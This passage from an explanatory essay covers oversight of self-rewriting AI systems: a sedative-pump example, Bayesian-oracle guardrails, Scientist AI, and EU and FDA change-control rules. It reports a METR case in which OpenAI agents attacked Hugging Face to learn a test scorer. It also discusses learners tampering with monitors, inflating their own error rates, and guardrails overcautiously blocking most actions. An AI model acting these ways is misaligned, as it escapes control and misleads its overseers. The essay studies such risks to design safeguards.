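| Weights that Claude received | Accuracy of the network | Claude's answer | Confidence |
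|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs in a new order | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Shuffled | 7.8% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

With the outputs in a new order, Claude found which four belonged together but didn't realise that they were the vehicles. It assumed the usual CIFAR-10 order and mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

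Claude made a similar mistake with a network for satellite images that was 99.57% accurate. It said, with 70% confidence, that the images were animal photographs. It correctly noticed that a green feature favoured one output, but it called that output "frog" when the output stood for trees.

Claude got some details right, such as that one network had gone through only about three training steps. Certain stored values start at 1 and keep nine-tenths of their old value at each step, so values near 0.9³, or 0.729, were good evidence of three steps. Claude could do sound calculations on parts of a network and still misunderstand what the network was for.

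These were mostly single runs with one language model, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Ahmed doesn't claim to refute the MIT results, but the experiments show that a checker needs to test a language model's explanation before relying on it. That would have been easy here, since running the satellite network on a few pictures of trees would have ruled out frogs. It is much harder to test an explanation of how a network will behave in a situation that nobody can safely create.

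Changing a network in a controlled way is difficult too. In *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, language models could write small control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to repair a fault without damaging something else. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four language models edit weaker ones so that the weaker models could perform six tasks. Most of the edits were as accurate as ordinary training on the same examples, but they worked less well when the wording of a task changed. As with the leap years, success on known cases did not establish that the model would work on new ones.

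The networks in the MIT experiments are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. A full understanding of frontier models is still a long way off, according to the article.

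## How can a system that keeps rewriting its models be kept under control?

If a system keeps learning after people approve it, it may be running a different program a month later, one that the original tests did not cover. Control is easiest when people fix the language, the goal and the rules for learning, and let the system change only the programs it writes. Even then, its estimate of what is safe depends on which hypotheses it has found.

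### Three kinds of change

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a sedative. Its software predicts how each dose will affect the patient's breathing, and it rewrites its model as new readings arrive. The software could change in three ways:

- *Its beliefs, within a fixed language.* The pump replaces a simple model of the patient's breathing with one that adds a daily cycle. AutoGP makes changes like this.
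- *The language itself.* The pump stores a new routine for overnight changes, as DreamCoder might, or gains an instruction that reads the patient's other prescriptions.
- *Its goal or its learning procedure.* The pump starts aiming for fewer alarms instead of steady breathing, or adopts new models after a weaker test.

Changes of belief are the easiest to supervise, because people can prove some properties of every program in the language at once. If programs in the language can read only breathing and past doses, none of them can base a prediction on the patient's insurance. A limit in the pump's hardware can also keep every dose below a fixed maximum, whatever the software predicts.

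But nobody can inspect every program in advance. AutoGP has five basic patterns and three ways of joining them, which give about 163 million structures with six patterns or fewer, and the airline program quoted earlier has six. An overseer therefore has to run each new program on stored cases and check where its predictions differ from the approved version's. Engadget suggested in 2017 that self-adjusting models don't need constant oversight. That is most plausible for this kind of change, but someone still has to follow up the differences.

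A new routine that only abbreviates existing code leaves the proof about insurance intact. But as we saw with "keep the last word", it can still change the system's predictions without any new data. The overseer can check for this by calculating the posterior from the same data with and without the routine. Adding an instruction that reads prescriptions is more serious, because people have to redo the proof. If the system writes Python, people can prove little about the language as a whole, so they have to limit which files, networks and devices the code can reach.

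Changes to the goal or the learning procedure need the strictest control, because they affect how the system judges all its later changes. In the number game with 5% slips, the number 10 cut the lead of "powers of two" by a factor of 39. If the learner could raise the slip rate to 50%, 10 would cut it by a factor of only 3, so the learner could dismiss most of the evidence against the rule it currently ranks highest. A system can reasonably infer the slip rate from data, under a prior that people chose, but it should not be able to raise the rate because doing so improves its score.

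People should approve changes to the system's models, and keep the goal, the tests and the rules for adopting new models where the system can't edit them. AlphaEvolve comes fairly close to this, since people supply its evaluator. Absolute Zero is harder to supervise, because training keeps changing the language model that generates its problems.

### What an overseer can learn from a posterior

Suppose the pump could raise the dose, and three programs fit the readings so far. The weights and risks here are invented.

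| Program | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient clears the drug at the usual rate | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The patient clears it slowly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| The drug reacts with another medicine | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0080 |

The best program estimates a 0.1% chance of harm, and the most cautious estimates 80%. The average, which is the sum of the last column, is about 1%. If the hospital accepts risks of up to 2%, it would allow the higher dose based on the best program or the average, but not based on the most cautious program.

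More than four-fifths of the average risk comes from a program with only 1% of the weight. Knowing this, a doctor can check whether the patient takes the other medicine. A system that kept only the best program would report a risk of 0.1% and give the doctor no reason to check.

If the weights are accurate, the average is the right estimate for a single patient, but it can mislead people about repeated decisions. Suppose the uncertainty is about the drug itself and the hospital gives the higher dose to 1,000 patients who all take the other medicine. The average is about 10 injuries, but the actual number would probably be close to 1, 10 or 800. Someone responsible for the whole hospital may reasonably care more about the 1% chance of 800 injuries than about the average.

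### How improbable a danger can people ignore?

The water-tank example introduced the idea of judging an action by the most dangerous hypothesis that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how plausible a hypothesis has to be to count, and when the resulting risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

Their simplest rule multiplies each program's weight by its estimate of the chance of harm, then uses the estimate from the program with the largest product. In the table, the largest product is 0.008, and that program's estimate is 80%. Given enough independent observations from one unchanging source, the rule's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the pump's readings aren't independent, since each dose affects the next reading.

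For data like the pump's, they use a different rule. A program counts as plausible if:

its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all more probable programs)

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the system is. The risk estimate is the highest that any plausible program gives.

| α | Programs that count | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Usual rate | 0.1% |
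| 0.05 | Usual rate, slow rate | 1% |
| 0.004 | All three | 80% |

The guarantee comes from a limit on how far evidence can mislead the learner. Suppose the true program starts with a prior weight of 0.1, so 1 divided by its weight is 10. As data come in, this number doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 10/200, or 5%. In the same way, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of turning $10 into $200. If α is less than 0.005, then with at least 95% probability the true program's weight always stays above 0.005, the program always counts, and the estimate never falls below the true risk.

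Nobody knows the true program's prior, but α has to be smaller than it. In a large language, that prior might be 2^−20, and the same guarantee would need α below about 5 in 100 million. With α that small, the system has to take into account many very strange programs, some of which will probably predict disaster from almost anything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the resulting overcaution among their open problems.

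The rules were tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. The machine explodes if any reward is too high, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. The player learns about the list over up to 25 turns, while a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk is too high.

With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes fewer. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so the 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applied only when the guardrail was extremely cautious, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer intermediate values of α to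 simply using the average risk.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list didn't keep the player safe when it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion. Anyone who sets a limit on the risk of each dose from the pump also has to consider how many doses it will give.

The bound also assumes that the system has the right program and an accurate weight for it. Sequential Monte Carlo can lose improbable programs by chance, as we saw with the number game. With 60 particles, the pump would have a 55% chance of losing every copy of the program with the 1% weight when it resampled. If it did, it would report an average risk of about 0.2% and a highest risk of 1%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the whole set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. One remedy would be to search for dangerous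 programs deliberately, for example by asking a language model how the higher dose could cause harm and then weighing each answer against the readings.

A learner can also confuse harm with the record of harm. One program might predict when the patient is in danger, and another when the monitor will record danger. While the monitor works, the two make the same predictions, so more data can't change their relative odds. If someone disconnects the monitor, the new readings raise the probability of the program about the record, which predicts no harm. A small enough α keeps both programs in the plausible set until then. If the program about real harm also counts tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

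### A predictor without goals

A guardrail doesn't help if the predictor it relies on hides danger to pursue its own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. People could use it for research or to check what other AI systems are about to do. To keep it from developing goals, the paper suggests using a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the world, and limiting some questions to hypothetical situations.

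LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, published a formal version of Scientist AI in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor, a network trained to approximate the posterior over statements in ordinary language. A second component proposes statements that might explain the answer, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. This resembles the systems that weigh hypotheses written in English. Scientist AI is closely related to Bayesian program synthesis but isn't an example of it, because its hypotheses don't have to be programs.

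Two features of its training are meant to keep the predictor honest. The training data separate "someone wrote that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe", so the system has to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The consequences of the system's answers also play no part in its training, a property the paper calls *consequence-invariance*.

The airline forecasts show why this second feature matters. Suppose an airline adds flights whenever the system predicts high demand, and the extra flights attract passengers. If the developers keep whichever version of the system had the most accurate forecasts afterwards, they will favour versions whose forecasts help cause the demand they predict, even though nobody asked for a system that influences demand. Under the proposal, the developers can add the new passenger numbers to the data for a later training run, but they can't choose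 between versions based on what happened after each one made its forecasts.

This suits a system that people retrain at intervals better than one that learns continuously. A continuously learning pump would learn from the results of its own doses, as Schema and Twin learn from the results of their own moves. It would need a way to use those results as evidence while ignoring whether they met its goal.

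The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

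Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to understate many risks in a coordinated way. If it had to make 20 independent mistakes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards dangerous predictors for the harm they could do. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, though LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test the assumptions.

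But mistakes are often not independent. If the predictor wrongly rates two medicines as safe together, it will understate the risk for every patient who takes both, even without any coordination or hidden aim. The paper excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which is reasonable for an argument about hidden goals, but a hospital would still have to deal with them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond to several other objections. One is that training might produce a network with its own goals even though nothing rewarded them. They reply that such a network would still have to give a coordinated set of false estimates, which the theorem shows to be improbable if *R* and *C* are small. Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that it doesn't put into words. They concede that their design solves only part of this problem, because some of the network's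 internal beliefs might have no equivalent in ordinary language.

The guarantee also compares the predictor with the ideal posterior, not with the truth. If the data contain no sign that the two medicines react, even an excellent predictor will miss the danger. The theorem doesn't cover misuse of the predictor or agents built around it. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no algorithm for doing so.

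The slot-machine experiment shows that a guardrail can prevent harm by blocking nearly everything, so there can be a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The claim in LawZero's announcement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" may still be true of the predictor, since the honesty that makes it accurate also makes it safer.

### Limits on experiments

Expected information gain does not account for an experiment's side effects. Suppose a new patient arrives, and the pump considers only two programs, with equal weights. In the first, the patient clears the drug at the usual rate, and in the second, the patient has a dangerous reaction. A large dose would stop the patient's breathing only if the second program is right. The result would show which program is right, so the experiment has an expected gain of 1 bit.

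A small dose is safer but less conclusive. If it causes a slight change in breathing 10% of the time under the first program and 90% of the time under the second, it provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. A system that chose the most informative experiment would give the large dose. But if the readings are independent, four small doses would provide about 0.92 bits, nearly as much as the large dose, without the danger.

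An obvious guardrail is to remove any experiment that is too risky according to a plausible program, then choose the most informative of the rest. But this can prevent the system from correcting a false prediction of harm, as happened with AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier. In the earlier table, the program that predicts a reaction has a weight of 0.01. If the guardrail never allows the higher dose, the pump will never collect direct evidence against that program.

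Evidence that is safe to collect can lower a program's weight enough for the guardrail to ignore it. Suppose the threshold is 0.001, and each blood test result is half as probable under the least probable program as under the others. Four such results would be enough. Records from patients whose doctors had already prescribed the higher dose could also help, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

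These precautions work only against dangers that the system's model includes, so people also need limits that don't depend on that model. They can list the instruments the system may use, cap the size and number of experiments, and require a person's approval for anything that can't be undone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Those agents weren't Bayesian program synthesisers, but the case shows that an AI system can do harm while looking for information.

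The issue will matter more as AI systems gain access to laboratories. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, run them with automated equipment and use the results to choose the next ones. ARIA considers this work early-stage. Twin searches inside a program before it moves, which can't damage anything outside the computer, but a laboratory system has to try some of its ideas on real materials.

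### What European law allows

Under the EU's AI Act, a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a later change is a *substantial modification* if the assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

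According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. The same passage gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This leaves open whether the changes a system makes to its own models could bring it under the rules, even if no one at the company has altered it.

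The exception for learning is easiest to apply when a provider can say how the system will change. Schnurr says the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as they can, to avoid further assessments. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes the exception covers.

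Small changes can also add up. Suppose each monthly update of a hiring system may alter no more than 2% of its decisions. After a year, as many as 24% could differ from the approved version's, although no single update broke the limit. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he notes that this would add to companies' costs. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. Comparing every update with the approved version, as well as with the previous one, would catch such drift earlier.

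An update that works well in one system can cause trouble in another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards, with alarms that go off sooner for patients with high scores. If the first system recalibrates its scores, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the monitoring system. A shared library of routines creates the same problem, because improving a routine for one program can break another program that relied on the old behaviour.

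The Act fits general-purpose agents less well, because there may be no original assessment to compare them with. A company might give an agent access to its files for office work, and the agent might start ranking job applicants as part of a larger task. Schnurr points out that the law depends on identifying someone who changed the system's purpose, but in this case nobody decided to change it.

Rules about retraining don't fully cover this gap either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that the test in the guidelines for general-purpose models is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk may have changed substantially. The amount of computation is only a rough indicator of such a change. That test is sensible because a better harness, such as Schema, can improve a system without retraining.

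### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure. A company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a medical device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

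The agency issued its final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final title refers to AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning. This wider scope should make the guidance easier to apply to software that searches for programs.

For the sedative pump, a plan could specify the language its programs are written in, the data it may learn from, the largest dose it may give, and the tests a new program must pass before it controls the pump. The plan could also require the pump to keep the approved program and switch back to it if the new one performs badly.

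The tests need to allow for how often the pump's program changes. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of bad programs. That may be acceptable for one update, but if the pump proposed a bad program every day, the chance of at least one passing within a year would be 97%. To keep that yearly risk below 5%, the test could pass no more than about 1 in 7,300 bad programs. A plan should therefore limit the total risk over all the updates it permits.

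A harder problem is that the company can describe how the pump will search for new models, but not which models it will find. The European and American rules might apply to each kind of change as follows, though this is a plausible reading and not settled law.

| Change | What the company can specify beforehand | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or numbers in existing programs | The permitted range and the tests | Fits both sets of rules well |
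| A new program in the same language | The language, the limits and the tests, but not the program | Could fit, if regulators accept limits in place of a list of changes |
| A routine that abbreviates existing code | How the system chooses routines, and a comparison of predictions | Uncertain, because the prior changes too |
| An instruction that reads a new kind of data | Very little, unless the company already has it in mind | Probably needs a new review |
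| A new goal or learning procedure | Very little | Should need a new review |

The second row matters most for Bayesian program synthesis. If "predetermined" means that the company has to list every new model structure, a system like AutoGP could hardly use its main ability after approval. If naming the search procedure is enough, the company could get approval for almost anything a Python program can do. A workable standard would fall between the two. It would require a language small enough for people to prove useful limits on every program in it, and tests strict enough to account for the number of updates.

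Companies could still let a system extend its language, as long as they did it away from patients. One copy of the software would run in the hospital with a fixed language, while another tried out new instructions on recorded data. When the second copy found a useful one, people would review it and apply to add it to the approved version. The pump would improve more slowly, and a patient who needed the new instruction before it was approved would have to rely on a doctor.
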